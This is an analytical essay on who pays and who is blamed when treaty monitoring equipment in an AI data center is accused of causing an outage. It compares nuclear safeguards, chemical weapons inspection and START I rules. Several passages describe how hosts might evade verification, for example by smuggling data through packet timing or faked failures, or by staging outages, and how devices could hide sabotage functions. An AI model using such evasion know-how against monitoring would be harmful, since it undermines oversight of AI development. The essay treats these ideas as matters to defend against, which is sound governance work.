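# Liability, compensation and attribution when treaty monitoring equipment is blamed for a data center outage

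## How monitoring equipment could be blamed for an outage

Treaty monitoring of data centers is a proposed way to check that states keep an agreement on artificial intelligence. A foreign government or an international body would place devices inside another country's data centers, where companies train and run AI models on specialized chips, to gather evidence of what the chips are doing. No one has yet installed such equipment under a treaty. But parts of large data centers fail every day, so a data center with a foreign device inside it would eventually have an outage.

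Suppose a data center with 200,000 AI chips loses all outside contact one night. Its fiber-optic lines run through a network tap that a rival government supplied under a treaty. The tap copies traffic, or records fingerprints of it, for someone else to check later. The host government announces that the tap cut the lines, hints at sabotage, asks for compensation and wants the device removed. The rival answers that the tap was working normally and that the fault lies in the data center's own network.

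The *host state* is the state where the monitored data center is located. The *operator* is the company or agency that runs the data center and bears the first loss when it stops. *Monitoring equipment* means the devices installed in a facility under a treaty to check compliance. The *verifier* is the foreign state or international body that installs or relies on this equipment. An *outage* is an unplanned loss of all or a substantial part of the data center's computing service.

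These parties have to settle what caused the outage, who owes what, and whether monitoring continues in the meantime. *Attribution* is a finding about what caused the outage and, if someone acted deliberately, who did it. It depends heavily on *chain of custody*, the record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and in what condition, so a tap that has spent two days in the host's workshop is weak evidence. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for a loss. Under *fault-based liability*, a party has this duty only if it acted carelessly or broke a rule, while under *strict liability* the claimant only has to show causation. *Immunity*, the protection of states, international bodies and their staff from national courts, may prevent the operator from suing at all. A *facility agreement* applies the treaty's inspection rules to a specific building, and is the natural place to set out what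 happens to the equipment during a dispute. The verifier fears a *monitoring gap*, a period in which the equipment is absent or not recording.

### Devices that only observe

Whether a monitoring device can stop a data center depends mostly on where it is installed. A device that only observes can fail without stopping the facility, but if a device in the path of data or power fails, it cuts off that flow.

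A power sensor can pose almost no risk to the chip it measures. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of supply current to a single Nvidia H200, a GPU (the type of chip that does most AI work). The clamp-on probe was a Rogowski coil, a loop around the cable that detects changes in its current. The chip's power does not flow through the coil, so the chip keeps running if the coil fails. The realistic risk comes from installing the sensors. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, estimate that precise monitoring may need a sensor or tap for every data center AI chip, which means millions of devices, though one per server rack might be enough if the verifier accepts larger errors. Technicians who reach into live servers that many times will knock some connectors loose.

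Cameras and seals could do harm in even fewer ways. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes security cameras and physical inspections to confirm that declared chips stay in their data centers. A camera could short out a circuit it shares with important equipment, or an installer could drill through a cable. A seal, which shows whether someone has opened a door or a case, cannot cause an electrical fault, but it can prolong one if a technician waits for permission to break it.

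Passive network taps are a borderline case. Data centers send most of their longer-distance traffic as light through glass fiber, and a passive tap is a splitter that diverts a little of that light to the verifier's recorder. It needs no power and adds no meaningful delay, but it dims the signal. If a fraction *f* of the light continues to its destination, the loss in decibels is −10 log₁₀(*f*). A splitter that takes a tenth of the light therefore causes a loss of about 0.46 dB, which splices and imperfections push above half a decibel. Each connector adds roughly another 0.35 dB. If the total loss exceeds what the receiver can tolerate, the link fails.

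*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya last updated in April 2026, calculates how much light the links in common AI hardware can lose. Links between large groups of chips can usually spare the light a splitter takes, but many short links inside a group can do so only if the splitter takes just a twentieth and the cables run directly from end to end. Meta's published measurements from its own data centers show a long tail of links that already receive weak light, and Cankaya expects half a decibel of extra loss to measurably raise the failure rate across a fleet. A brief dropout on one link may stall a training job spread over thousands of chips.

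Lasers also dim with age. A link with a splitter could work for three years and then fail because the laser has become too dim, even though its light would still have been enough without the splitter. One side could reasonably blame the splitter and the other the aging laser.

### Devices in the path of data or power

The tap in the hypothetical dispute is more likely to be an active one, which receives every packet of data and sends it on again. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway of this kind because a splitter would let through any messages that an operator could hide in the exact timing of packets or in the spare fields of their headers. The gateway holds packets in a buffer, overwrites the free header fields with random values that both sides helped to generate, and releases the packets on a fixed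 schedule. It also sends the verifier a hash, or short fingerprint, of the contents. For the scheme to work, all traffic between the chips and the outside world has to go through such gateways.

A gateway can take a facility offline in several ways. It can lose power. An error in the tables that match rewritten headers to live connections can break those connections. The device can also cut the data stream in the middle of a packet, which Cankaya warns would cripple communication even though the hardware is running. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 GPUs serving customers earns about $100,000 a day. A data center with 200,000 GPUs has nearly 800 such units, so a bad firmware update that hit every gateway at once would cost about $78 million a day in revenue.

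Cankaya does not expect reliability to be a serious obstacle, because ordinary network equipment is more complicated and works well, and operators can install spares. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of comparable devices to record trading traffic, where a slow or broken line costs money immediately. A verifier would surely cite this, and it is decent evidence, but it concerns copying traffic. Rewriting every packet is harder. Engineers have built rewriting devices for fast links, but those designs assume that one party controls and trusts the device.

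Copper cables carry much of the traffic inside a rack. Nobody can split an electrical signal passively at these speeds, so a tap on copper has to read the signal and retransmit it, unless the maker of the network switch builds the tap in.

Bandwidth limiters can cause an outage even when they work as the treaty requires. Servers must exchange huge amounts of data to train a large model but very little to answer users' questions, so a cap on traffic between servers could block training without disrupting other work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea on four GPUs in two servers. Their monitor raises an alert when traffic passes a threshold but does not block it. They also consider a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second, which would make training impractically slow. In their tests, text, image and video generation all stayed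 under that limit, but loading the model onto the servers exceeded it.

After a power dip, the servers restart and must reload their models. Llama 2 70B, one of the models tested, occupies about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision. At 1 megabyte per second, loading it would take about 39 hours, so a routine restart would cause a long outage even with no defect in any equipment. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing exceptions to the bandwidth limit for rare bursts, or using a server trusted by the verifier to check a model before passing it on. With the second option, the data center could not restart while the verifier's server was down.

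Monitoring equipment could also cause an outage by disrupting power or cooling. An operator might try to smuggle data around the taps by radio, by sound, or as a signal on the power cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) sketches a way to stop this (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI). The design puts a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks. Air, cooling water and cables enter through ducts with at least two right-angle bends, and filters on the power lines remove hidden signals. An undersized or clogged duct would let the chips overheat until they slow down or shut off. A filter that fails short would trip the breaker and cut power to every rack on that circuit. The design also relies on inspectors opening servers, which always causes some downtime.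 That downtime is planned, but a server that fails to restart afterwards would cause an unplanned outage.

### Hidden functions and mutual vetting

An outage could also be deliberate. Baker and colleagues warn that without strong precautions, someone could design taps or sensors with hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They propose mutual vetting, in which both sides examine the equipment before and during its use. All parties would adopt the same device designs, which would be as simple as possible, open to inspection, and perhaps jointly developed. The host side would watch the devices being made and assembled, scan them on arrival, and take apart a random sample. It would also limit what they can send and receive, in many cases by keeping them off the internet, so that the verifier could not easily send a command to many devices at once.

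The verifier worries instead that the host will interfere with the equipment. Baker and colleagues therefore want supply chains that the verifier trusts and tamper-evident enclosures, which show visible traces if anyone opens them, with routine inspection of a random sample. They describe the host-side precautions as challenging, which seems fair. The two sets of measures also conflict somewhat, because the host gains confidence by opening devices that the verifier wants to be sure nobody has opened.

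Random teardowns are good at catching widespread sabotage but can easily miss a single bad device, which may be all a saboteur needs if it is on the right cable. If a fraction *p* of the devices contains a hidden function, and an inspector who takes *n* of them apart always recognizes it, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. MIRI applies this formula to the verifier's inspections of the host's hardware. Taking apart 300 devices finds a bad one about 95% of the time if one in a hundred is bad, but only about 3% of the time if there is just one among 10,000.

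Disconnecting the equipment from the internet is a good defense for a current probe but a poor fit for a gateway that must handle outside traffic, because a trigger could in principle arrive inside an ordinary customer's request. Cankaya and colleagues add passive splitters around the device as another safeguard, so that each side can check what the other side's components are sending. The host could confirm that only the agreed hashes go to the verifier. Splitters would not reveal a dormant shutdown function before someone used it, but if placed correctly they could record when packets stopped coming out of the device while others were still going in.

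Vetting can make sabotage difficult and unlikely, but it cannot give a host certainty. After an outage, a host that wants to doubt the equipment will always find a reason to.

### How far the prototypes have come

In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that rules on data center computation could not be verified with the technology available then, but could be after about five years of serious effort. By late 2026, that effort had produced some components that worked at small scale. Kimpson's probe monitored one chip. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's bandwidth monitor is software that runs on the operator's own machines, and they call it trivially spoofable. The packet-rewriting gateway existed as a specification and a simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, but the specification was for links more than 2,000 times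 as fast.

Two companies have gone further by setting up hardware trials. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after July 2026, describes a pilot that the engineering firm is building with network taps on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the trial closest to the hypothetical dispute. Lucid, a startup, is fitting verification devices into the production path of two eight-GPU servers that run live workloads at a government-funded research institute, and the institute's red team can attack them. One of the devices starts before the server and checks the server's firmware. If designers let such a device block startup, a false alarm would keep a healthy server off.

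Lucid says this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It also reports that Amodo, in grading the field, rated both physical security and assurance that taps have been installed correctly as "not on track". This matters for damage rules because even the harmless devices become risky during installation, which is among the least developed parts of the technology. Neither a host nor a verifier could cite a record of how often this equipment fails across thousands of racks, because none exists.

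### Four explanations that look alike

Cankaya and colleagues point out that, from outside, a failure is just the absence of a complete response. At least four different explanations could fit the data center's loss of contact.

An outage may be an ordinary facility failure unrelated to the tap, such as a router crash, a stopped cooling pump or a bad configuration change. Cankaya and colleagues estimate about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day at the scale of 200,000 GPUs, so some faults will occur near monitoring equipment by chance.

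Monitoring equipment may cause an outage because it is defective or badly installed. A tap may overheat, its firmware may have a bug, or the installer may have bent a fiber too sharply. In these cases, nobody intended harm and the host's complaint is correct. The verifier still has strong reasons to deny the complaint, since an admission could cost money and weaken the case for keeping the other taps.

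An attacker could use the monitoring tap to sabotage the data center. The attacker might be the verifier, but it could also be a third state or a criminal group that tampered with the supply chain or broke into the firmware. Tracing the outage to the tap therefore does not establish who the attacker was.

The host could stage an outage, or wait for a genuine breakdown, and blame the monitoring equipment. It controls the power, cooling, cables and software, so it can stop its own data center at any time. Proposals for AI verification commonly assume a host that agrees to monitoring and then cheats wherever the risk of detection is low. An outage would give such a host a respectable reason to remove a device that the treaty otherwise protects. Hosts have made accusations of this kind against monitoring equipment before.

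An operator could smuggle out information a few bits at a time by faking hardware failures and choosing when each one happens. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the gateway could mask this signal by injecting "pseudo-failures" of its own, which nobody outside could tell from real ones. This might defend against smuggling, but it would make it even harder to establish what caused an outage. A verifier whose device interrupts traffic on purpose, even rarely and with the host's consent, will struggle to persuade anyone that it did not cause a major outage, unless the device logs every failure it injects and the host can check that log.

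More than one of these explanations can apply to the same outage. A defective tap might drop one link for ten minutes, and the operator, on the host state's instructions, might leave the backup link switched off so that the outage lasts two days. The host would be right that the tap caused the first ten minutes, but the host itself would be responsible for nearly all of the loss.

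## What nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention say about damage

A host with good evidence that a network tap caused an outage still needs a rule that requires someone to pay for the damage. The closest rules come from two international bodies that already leave monitoring equipment in facilities they do not own. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and fuel plants to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical sites under the 1993 *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

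The verifier in both systems is an international body, whereas the tap in the opening hypothetical came from a rival government. The two systems' rules therefore carry over most easily to a treaty that creates an AI inspectorate.

### Duties and costs in the nuclear model

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The template for these agreements is INFCIRC/153, a 1972 document. Rockwood (2013), in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*, notes that agreements based on this template vary less than those based on the IAEA's older procedures. Any gap in the template is therefore likely to appear in dozens of agreements.

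Under paragraph 4, the IAEA must apply safeguards in a way designed to avoid hampering a state's economic development or causing "undue interference" in the operation of facilities. Its methods must also be consistent with the prudent management needed for economical and safe nuclear work.

The words "undue" and "designed" in this paragraph favor the verifier, which must only work in a manner "designed" to avoid "undue" interference. If a camera shorts out a circuit after six years of working well, it has interfered with the plant, but the IAEA could reply that it chose a sound camera and installed it properly. The reference to prudent management is more useful to a host, because it gives a judge an outside standard. If no careful network engineer would send all of a data center's traffic through a single gateway with no spare, a verifier that insisted on this would have a hard time defending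 it.

Paragraph 87, in the model's part on procedures, applies a similar standard to inspectors. They must try to avoid hampering or delaying a facility's operation or affecting its safety. They may not operate the facility or give orders to its staff, and must ask the operator to do anything they need done.

This is a sensible safety rule, but it makes blame harder to assign. Suppose an inspector asks for a tap on a particular fiber, and the operator's technician unplugs the wrong cable. The verifier would blame the operator, who would reply that nobody would have touched the cable without the request. INFCIRC/153 has no rule for a reasonable request that someone carries out badly.

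The host also has a say over the equipment. Under paragraph 75, the IAEA may install its own instruments and attach seals only if the host has agreed and the Subsidiary Arrangements specify it. These arrangements set out the details of each safeguards agreement and include a "facility attachment" for each plant, which is the nuclear version of a facility agreement. A host that approved a tap's position in writing would have little ground to object to that position later, but it would not have consented to a defective tap. The need for approval also gives the host some leverage, since it can ask for a damage clause before it signs. The two sides can change the Subsidiary Arrangements without amending the treaty.

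Paragraph 15 covers only expenses. Each side pays for its own part of the work. The IAEA reimburses a member state, or a company there, for extraordinary expenses caused by a specific IAEA request, if the IAEA agreed to do so in advance. It also pays for any additional measurements or samples that its inspectors ask for. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), each facility attachment lists the services for which the IAEA may agree to pay.

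An operator might use this rule to recover the overtime it paid to move cables for an inspector, but not the revenue it lost when the cables failed, because no one would have requested the outage or agreed in advance to pay for it.

The history of the expense rule is encouraging for anyone drafting a damage rule. Rockwood reports that questions about who should bear particular expenses came up for years. In 1990 the IAEA's Director General presented a uniform policy, and the Secretariat has since written its financial provisions into the Subsidiary Arrangements. The IAEA thus standardized its payment rules one level below the treaty, without reopening every agreement, and could presumably do the same for damage.

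Paragraph 16 covers the worst case, a nuclear accident that injures people or damages property outside the plant. If national law protects the host's own citizens from such claims, for instance through insurance, the host must give the IAEA and its officials the same protection. The negotiators thus wrote a specific rule for the largest losses, but it protects the verifier, and victims must rely on whatever compensation laws the host has. A similar clause would give an AI inspectorate no protection unless the host had a comparable law for data centers.

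### What paragraph 17 leaves open

All other damage falls under paragraph 17, a single sentence. It says that any claim by one party to the agreement against the other for damage resulting from the implementation of safeguards "shall be settled in accordance with international law". This would cover both a fire started by a camera and a host's destruction of the camera. The IAEA's guidance quotes the sentence without explaining it or giving an example of a claim. The disputed costs that Rockwood mentions were ordinary expenses, so they don't show how the sentence applies to damage.

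The sentence establishes that the IAEA can owe compensation, but it leaves most other questions open, including whether the host must show fault. Under international law, a state or international body generally has to pay for harm only when it has broken an obligation. Liability for harm from lawful conduct usually requires a treaty that creates it. A host would therefore have to show that the IAEA broke a duty, most likely the one in paragraph 4 or paragraph 87. Both duties concern how the IAEA plans its work, so its liability would be close to fault-based.

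A host could also argue that liability is strict, meaning that causation is enough, because paragraph 17 covers damage "resulting from" safeguards and does not mention a breach. The IAEA would answer that these words only identify which claims the paragraph covers, and that the test for liability comes from international law. The IAEA's reading seems better, because a strict liability rule would have had little need to refer to international law. But a tribunal could reasonably disagree, and the entire claim may depend on which reading it adopts.

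INFCIRC/153 also has no rules on proof, such as who bears the burden or whether a suspect device must be preserved, and it does not explain how to divide a loss with several causes. In the earlier example, a defective tap drops a link for ten minutes, and the host then leaves the backup off for two days. By Cankaya's revenue estimate, a data center with 200,000 GPUs all serving customers would lose about $540,000 in the ten minutes and $156 million in the two days. Both losses arguably "result from" the tap, so the rule for dividing the loss could matter more than the rule on fault.

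The parties could also dispute whether "any damage" covers lost revenue. If a faulty device burns out a network switch, that is clearly damage. In many data center outages, however, the chips would sit idle and undamaged, and almost the whole loss would be income. "Any damage" is broad enough to include lost income, but a verifier facing a large bill would argue that it means only physical damage.

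There is no time limit for claims. The host must keep its accounting and operating records for at least five years, but these cover nuclear material, and the model agreement does not require the IAEA to keep the logs of its own instruments. This could be a serious gap when an aging laser and a passive tap may both have dimmed a link, because the installation records may be the best evidence and the verifier could have discarded them.

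Paragraph 17 gives no rights to the operator. The parties to the agreement are the state and the IAEA, so a private company has to persuade its government to bring a claim. The government might refuse, or trade the claim for a diplomatic favor. It might also bring a claim the company does not believe. If the government is using an outage as a pretext, the operator's engineers may know this better than anyone, but paragraph 17 gives them no independent way to say so.

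### The route to arbitration

Paragraphs 20 to 22 set out how the state and the IAEA settle disputes. Either side can demand consultations. The state can also ask the Board of Governors, a body of member states that oversees the IAEA, to consider the question, and the Board must invite the state to take part in the discussion.

If these talks fail, either side can demand binding arbitration. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third as chair. If a side has not named its arbitrator within 30 days of the request, or the two arbitrators have not chosen a chair within 30 days of the second appointment, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment, so neither can prevent a hearing by refusing to cooperate. The tribunal sets its own procedure and decides by at least two of its three votes.

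Rockwood explains that the agreements need this arbitration clause because national courts have no jurisdiction over the IAEA, and only states can be parties to a case at the International Court of Justice. Without arbitration, no existing court could decide a dispute between the IAEA and a state over a safeguards agreement.

The clause covers disputes about the "interpretation or application" of the agreement. The IAEA seems to have only a weak argument that this excludes purely technical questions, such as whether a tap's power supply failed, because nobody can apply paragraph 17 without first deciding what caused the damage.

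The exception in paragraph 22 is a bigger danger for the host. It prevents the host from arbitrating over a Board finding, under paragraph 19, that the IAEA is unable to verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. It also covers the Board's response to that finding, which can include reporting the state to the United Nations Security Council. If a host blames a device for an outage and removes it, and the Board then makes such a finding, the host can arbitrate over the outage but not over the finding, even though it would argue in both cases that the device was dangerous. A dispute also does not suspend the Board's power to demand urgent action. A host with an honest claim therefore has good reason to leave the device in place until someone has examined it.

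### What immunity does to an operator's lawsuit

The IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) blocks companies from suing the agency in their own country, which most would prefer to waiting for their government to act. Section 3 protects the IAEA and its property from "every form of legal process" unless the agency expressly waives its immunity in a particular case. Other sections protect its staff and outside experts from lawsuits over their official acts. Some member states have never joined the agreement, but Rockwood writes that all safeguards agreements incorporate its relevant provisions.

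The immunity also covers evidence. Under section 4, nobody may search, confiscate or otherwise interfere with IAEA property, wherever it is and whoever holds it. Section 5 protects all IAEA documents. If the same rules applied to an AI inspectorate, the police could not seize a tap in the operator's own rack, and the operator's experts could not open it without permission. The logs would be just as hard to get. A host could therefore have a valid claim but no lawful way to collect the best evidence for it.

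Ownership of the tap matters, but it probably would not settle whether the tap is protected. If the operator owned the tap and the verifier only received its output, the operator could argue that the tap was not the verifier's property. But the 1959 agreement also protects property in the IAEA's custody, and a verifier that controls the seals and encryption keys could claim custody. A new treaty should settle this explicitly, perhaps by allowing joint examination of any device after an outage, whoever owns it.

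The IAEA has the right and the duty to lift an inspector's immunity if, in its own opinion, the immunity would impede justice and lifting it would not harm the IAEA's interests. It has no such duty to lift its own immunity. Even if the IAEA waived that immunity and lost in court, the waiver could not extend to enforcement, so the operator could not seize the IAEA's bank account. The IAEA also has the legal capacity to sue, so an operator that broke a seal while looking for the cause of an outage might become the defendant.

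Section 33 offers the operator a partial way around these obstacles. It requires the IAEA to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for disputes of a private character to which the agency is a party, and for disputes involving an official whose immunity it has not waived. An operator could argue that damage to a company's network is clearly a private dispute. The IAEA could reply that placing equipment under a treaty is a public function, and that only the state can claim under paragraph 17. Section 33 does not specify a tribunal, a deadline or the applicable law, so even an operator with the better argument might wait a long time for a forum to hear the claim.

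The operator's government could then complain that the IAEA was violating section 33 of the immunities agreement. Disputes about that agreement are handled differently from disputes about safeguards. Unless the two sides agree on another method, they must ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on the legal question and accept it as decisive. This would be slow, and would probably establish only that the operator deserves a hearing.

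The operator could also sue the company that made the device. The 1959 agreement protects the IAEA, its staff and experts, and national representatives at its meetings, but it does not mention manufacturers. A supplier of network taps for data centers would therefore demand that the verifier cover its losses from such lawsuits, or charge a great deal for each tap. The operator would still have trouble proving its case if the tap and its records remained off limits.

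A host that suspects an abuse of immunity, such as an inspector using protected baggage to bring in hardware meant for sabotage, must first consult the IAEA. If consultation fails, the host can use the same advisory procedure. If the Court finds an abuse, the host may withhold the privilege concerned, as long as this doesn't prevent the IAEA from performing its principal functions. This remedy is narrow and doesn't include compensation.

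The most useful provision for a drafter is probably section 36 of the 1959 agreement, which lets a state and the IAEA sign supplemental agreements that extend or curtail the immunities. Without changing the 1959 agreement, they could agree, for example, that immunity does not apply to outage claims below a fixed amount.

### Stronger testing rights under the chemical rules

Chemical inspectors have even broader personal protection. Under Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, they have diplomatic immunity while in the country and keep it afterwards for their official acts. The OPCW's Director-General may waive this immunity, but only expressly, and has no duty to do so. The OPCW's own immunity is less definite. The Convention grants the organization the immunity necessary for its functions and leaves the details to a separate agreement with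 each state. In a state without such an agreement, an operator could at least ask a local court whether immunity from an outage claim is necessary.

The rule on conduct, in paragraph 40 of Part II, resembles the nuclear one. Inspectors may not operate a facility and must ask its representative to carry out any operations they need. They must avoid "unnecessarily" hampering or delaying its work, which allows necessary delays, but they must also avoid affecting its safety, with no such qualification. A host whose cooling pumps stopped because of a monitoring device would therefore have a better claim than one whose customers only lost service. An AI treaty that copied this wording would need to define safety for a data center, where an outage might hurt nobody in the building but shut down a hospital's software.

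The chemical rules on equipment are clearly better for a host than the nuclear safeguards rules. Inspectors may bring only devices that match a list the member states have approved at their Conference. When the OPCW's Technical Secretariat draws up the list, it must consider safety at every type of facility where the devices are likely to be used. The Secretariat also keeps the equipment in its custody, calibrates it and protects it against unauthorized changes. The host can inspect each item at the border and turn away anything that does not match its approved description or lacks proof of authenticity.

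This border check would catch a substituted device, but not a flaw in the approved design. If every tap of a certain model crashes when it receives a rare kind of packet, each one will still match its description and pass the check.

Part III of the same annex partly addresses this problem by adding a right to test. It applies to facilities that store, destroy or have produced chemical weapons, and to certain facilities that handle the most dangerous agents for permitted purposes, where the Secretariat may install continuous monitoring instruments and seals. Under agreed procedures, the host may inspect any of these instruments and have it tested in front of the host's representatives. This right continues after the device goes into service, so a host could presumably use it after a breakdown. The host may also ask for copies of the data that the Secretariat has gathered about its facility.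 Together, these rights would give an AI host much of the evidence that it could not obtain under the nuclear immunities.

Part III also deals with malfunctions, but mostly from the verifier's side. The host must immediately report any event that may affect the monitoring system, and must work with the Secretariat to restore it. If the system shows an anomaly, the Secretariat must immediately find out whether the equipment malfunctioned or something happened at the facility, visiting the site if necessary. The negotiators were clearly worried that a facility might damage the monitoring system, but neither Part II nor Part III has a matching procedure for damage the system causes to the facility.

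The investigation still has some value for the host. A failed network tap would be an anomaly, so the verifier would have to investigate at once and report the problem to the host. But the verifier would be investigating its own equipment, and finding a malfunction could expose it to a claim.

Inspection reports are a poor substitute because they have no obvious place to record an inspector's mistake, such as unplugging the wrong cable. Inspectors meet the host within 24 hours of finishing, give it their preliminary findings in writing, and complete a final report within ten days. The host can attach written comments, but the report itself may contain only facts relevant to compliance with the Convention and an account of how well the host cooperated.

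### The one explicit rule on liability

Under paragraph 22 of the Convention's Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW is not liable if members of its Technical Secretariat breach confidentiality, so a company whose secrets leak could not make it pay compensation. The Director-General must investigate an alleged breach and punish the staff responsible, and may waive their immunity in serious cases. A special commission considers disputes between a state and the OPCW.

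Lawyers could interpret the Convention's exclusion of liability for leaks of confidential information in opposite ways. A host would say that the negotiators knew how to exclude liability and did so only for leaks, so the OPCW must be liable for other harm. The OPCW would say that excluding liability for leaks does not create a duty to pay for other harm. The host's argument shows that the Convention does not rule out a damage claim, but it doesn't provide a standard of fault, an amount of compensation or a court to hear the claim.

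The distinction would produce strange results for a network tap. The verifier might have to pay if the tap crashed for an hour, but would owe nothing if the tap copied a company's model weights and an inspector sold them, even though that loss could be enormous.

Facility agreements could fill the gap. The host and the OPCW must conclude one for each site under Part III, usually within 180 days of the site's declaration or of the treaty taking effect for the host. The Secretariat negotiates each agreement based on a model approved by the Conference, and the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, approves the result. Part III requires detailed arrangements for inspections, and the Confidentiality Annex adds topics such as access, samples, records and the use of monitoring equipment. Neither requires a clause on damage. A host that wanted one would have to persuade both the Secretariat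 and the Council to accept it, which would be hard to do alone. Including the clause in the model from the start would be much easier.

### The broken tap under each system

In a variation on the opening hypothetical, an international inspectorate supplied the tap, and the host leaves it in place and files a claim the next morning.

Under the nuclear rules, the operator's own lawsuit would fail almost immediately because of immunity. The host state could take over the claim, consult the inspectorate and then demand arbitration. Even if the inspectorate delayed, a tribunal could be ready after two or three months, depending on how quickly the President of the International Court of Justice made any missing appointments. The tribunal would then want to examine the tap and its logs, which the inspectorate could withhold, and the data center's own logs, which the host controls. It could ask both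 sides for all of this evidence and infer that whatever a side withheld would have hurt its case, but it could not send anyone in to collect it.

The claim would probably stall here. If the tribunal concluded that the tap failed, it would still have to decide, with almost no text to guide it, whether a well-designed device that fails puts its owner in breach and whether idle chips count as damage. A final award would bind the inspectorate, but the host state could not seize the inspectorate's assets to collect it. Any money would go to the host state, and the operator would depend on its government to pass it on.

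Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules, the host would start with better evidence. It could have tested the tap before the outage, and afterwards it could have the tap tested again with its own engineers watching. The inspectorate would already be investigating the anomaly. Within a week or two, both sides might know that a firmware bug had stopped the tap.

But if the inspectorate refused to pay, the host could not take this evidence to a court or tribunal on its own. Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the two sides to consult and seek a settlement by peaceful means of their choice. The Executive Council can offer to mediate and recommend a time limit, and the Conference can create a body to help, but neither can force the inspectorate into arbitration. The Convention allows referral to the International Court of Justice by mutual consent, but an international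 organization cannot be a party there. The Council or the Conference could request an advisory opinion from the Court with authorization from the UN General Assembly, but the host could not do so alone.

An AI treaty could combine the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on testing with the nuclear safeguards rules on arbitration. The host would then have a decent chance of proving what happened, and a tribunal would have to hear its claim. The treaty would still need to specify who pays when a tap simply breaks.

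## What bilateral arms control treaties say about damage

The closest models for a network tap supplied by a rival government are the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow. The most useful is START I, the 1991 treaty that cut US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. It let each country keep its own equipment and staff at the gates of the other's missile plants around the clock.

The treaty's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* sets detailed rules, including the maximum width of staff exits, but has no general rule on who pays if monitoring damages a plant. Its provisions on damage focus on prevention and leave most other questions to negotiation.

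### Equipment outside the fence

START allowed permanent monitoring at plants that assembled mobile intercontinental missiles or their first stages. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* names Votkinsk in Russia, Pavlograd in Ukraine and Promontory in Utah. Anything large enough to hold a missile had to leave through a single gate, where foreign monitors could check it. A monitoring team could have up to 30 members, who lived near the plant.

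The US State Department's *Annex 9 Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment* lists the equipment inspectors could install, including video cameras, infrared beams, road sensors, seals for unused gates, and devices that confirm that a camera's signal is genuine. Inspectors on short visits carried much less. The US State Department's *Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists a flashlight, a compass, a pocket calculator, a roll of tamper-indicating tape and other small items for each inspector.

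Most of the permanent equipment could only observe, and it stood in a strip outside the plant's fence. The main exceptions were the traffic lights and barriers at the exits, which the monitors operated. These were in the path of the plant's goods, as a gateway is in the path of a data center's traffic. A jammed barrier would delay a truck while work inside the plant continued, whereas a failed gateway would immediately cut off every customer behind it. START's negotiators faced a much smaller risk of expensive damage, which may partly explain why they wrote no rule for it.

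Under paragraph 19 of Section XVI, the host supplies the monitoring system's electricity at the verifier's request and expense. Annex 9 adds a backup generator, owned by the verifier, to keep the cameras working if the host's supply fails. Monitoring equipment in a data center should also have backup power, even if it is only a battery. A sensor that kept recording through a power failure could show that the failure began outside the monitoring equipment.

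The protocol doesn't establish who pays if a surge in the host's power supply destroys the verifier's cameras. The host may not interfere with the equipment, but an accidental surge is hardly interference. The lack of a damage rule could therefore hurt the verifier too.

### Agreeing on the equipment in advance

Paragraph 17 of Section VI requires the verifier to give the host a list of its equipment, with manufacturers and models. The two sides must agree on technical specifications before an item first arrives. A replacement with a similar purpose and characteristics also needs the host's agreement, which the host can give before delivery or after examining the item. If the two sides can't agree, or the replacement is substantially different, the question goes to the treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where both sides have representatives.

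An agreed specification would make it easier to assign blame for an outage. If a network tap crashes under a load within its specification, the verifier delivered a defective device. If the operator has since doubled its traffic and exceeded the specified limit, the verifier can reply that the host approved the tap for a smaller load.

Annex 9 lists the software for the monitors' computers as equipment, so a host could argue that an update is a replacement and therefore needs the host's agreement. Requiring agreement would protect the host from a bad update sent to every gateway at once, but it could also leave a known security hole open for weeks while the two governments talk. An attacker might use the hole to cause an outage. A data center treaty would need a faster procedure for urgent patches.

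The host may also examine equipment each time the verifier brings it into the country, to satisfy both sides that it cannot perform functions unrelated to monitoring. If the host concludes that an item can perform such functions, it may impound the item. The two sides then record their views in a joint document and store the item so that neither can access it alone.

Annex 7 extends this power to equipment already in use at the plant. If the host's escorts conclude that an installed device can perform an unrelated function, the verifier must stop using it, even if the monitoring team disagrees. The governments can discuss the disagreement later, through diplomats or in the joint commission.

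After an outage, a host could use this power if it alleged sabotage, and the monitoring gap would begin immediately. It could not use the power if the tap had simply broken, because a fault is not a hidden function. START therefore puts the host in a stronger position if it makes the more serious accusation of sabotage, whether or not it has good evidence.

Joint storage is a good safeguard for the evidence, but the device then leaves the country unless the host decides otherwise. If the host forgets to object, the verifier, which may itself be at fault, will take the most important evidence home.

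### Watching the equipment without touching it

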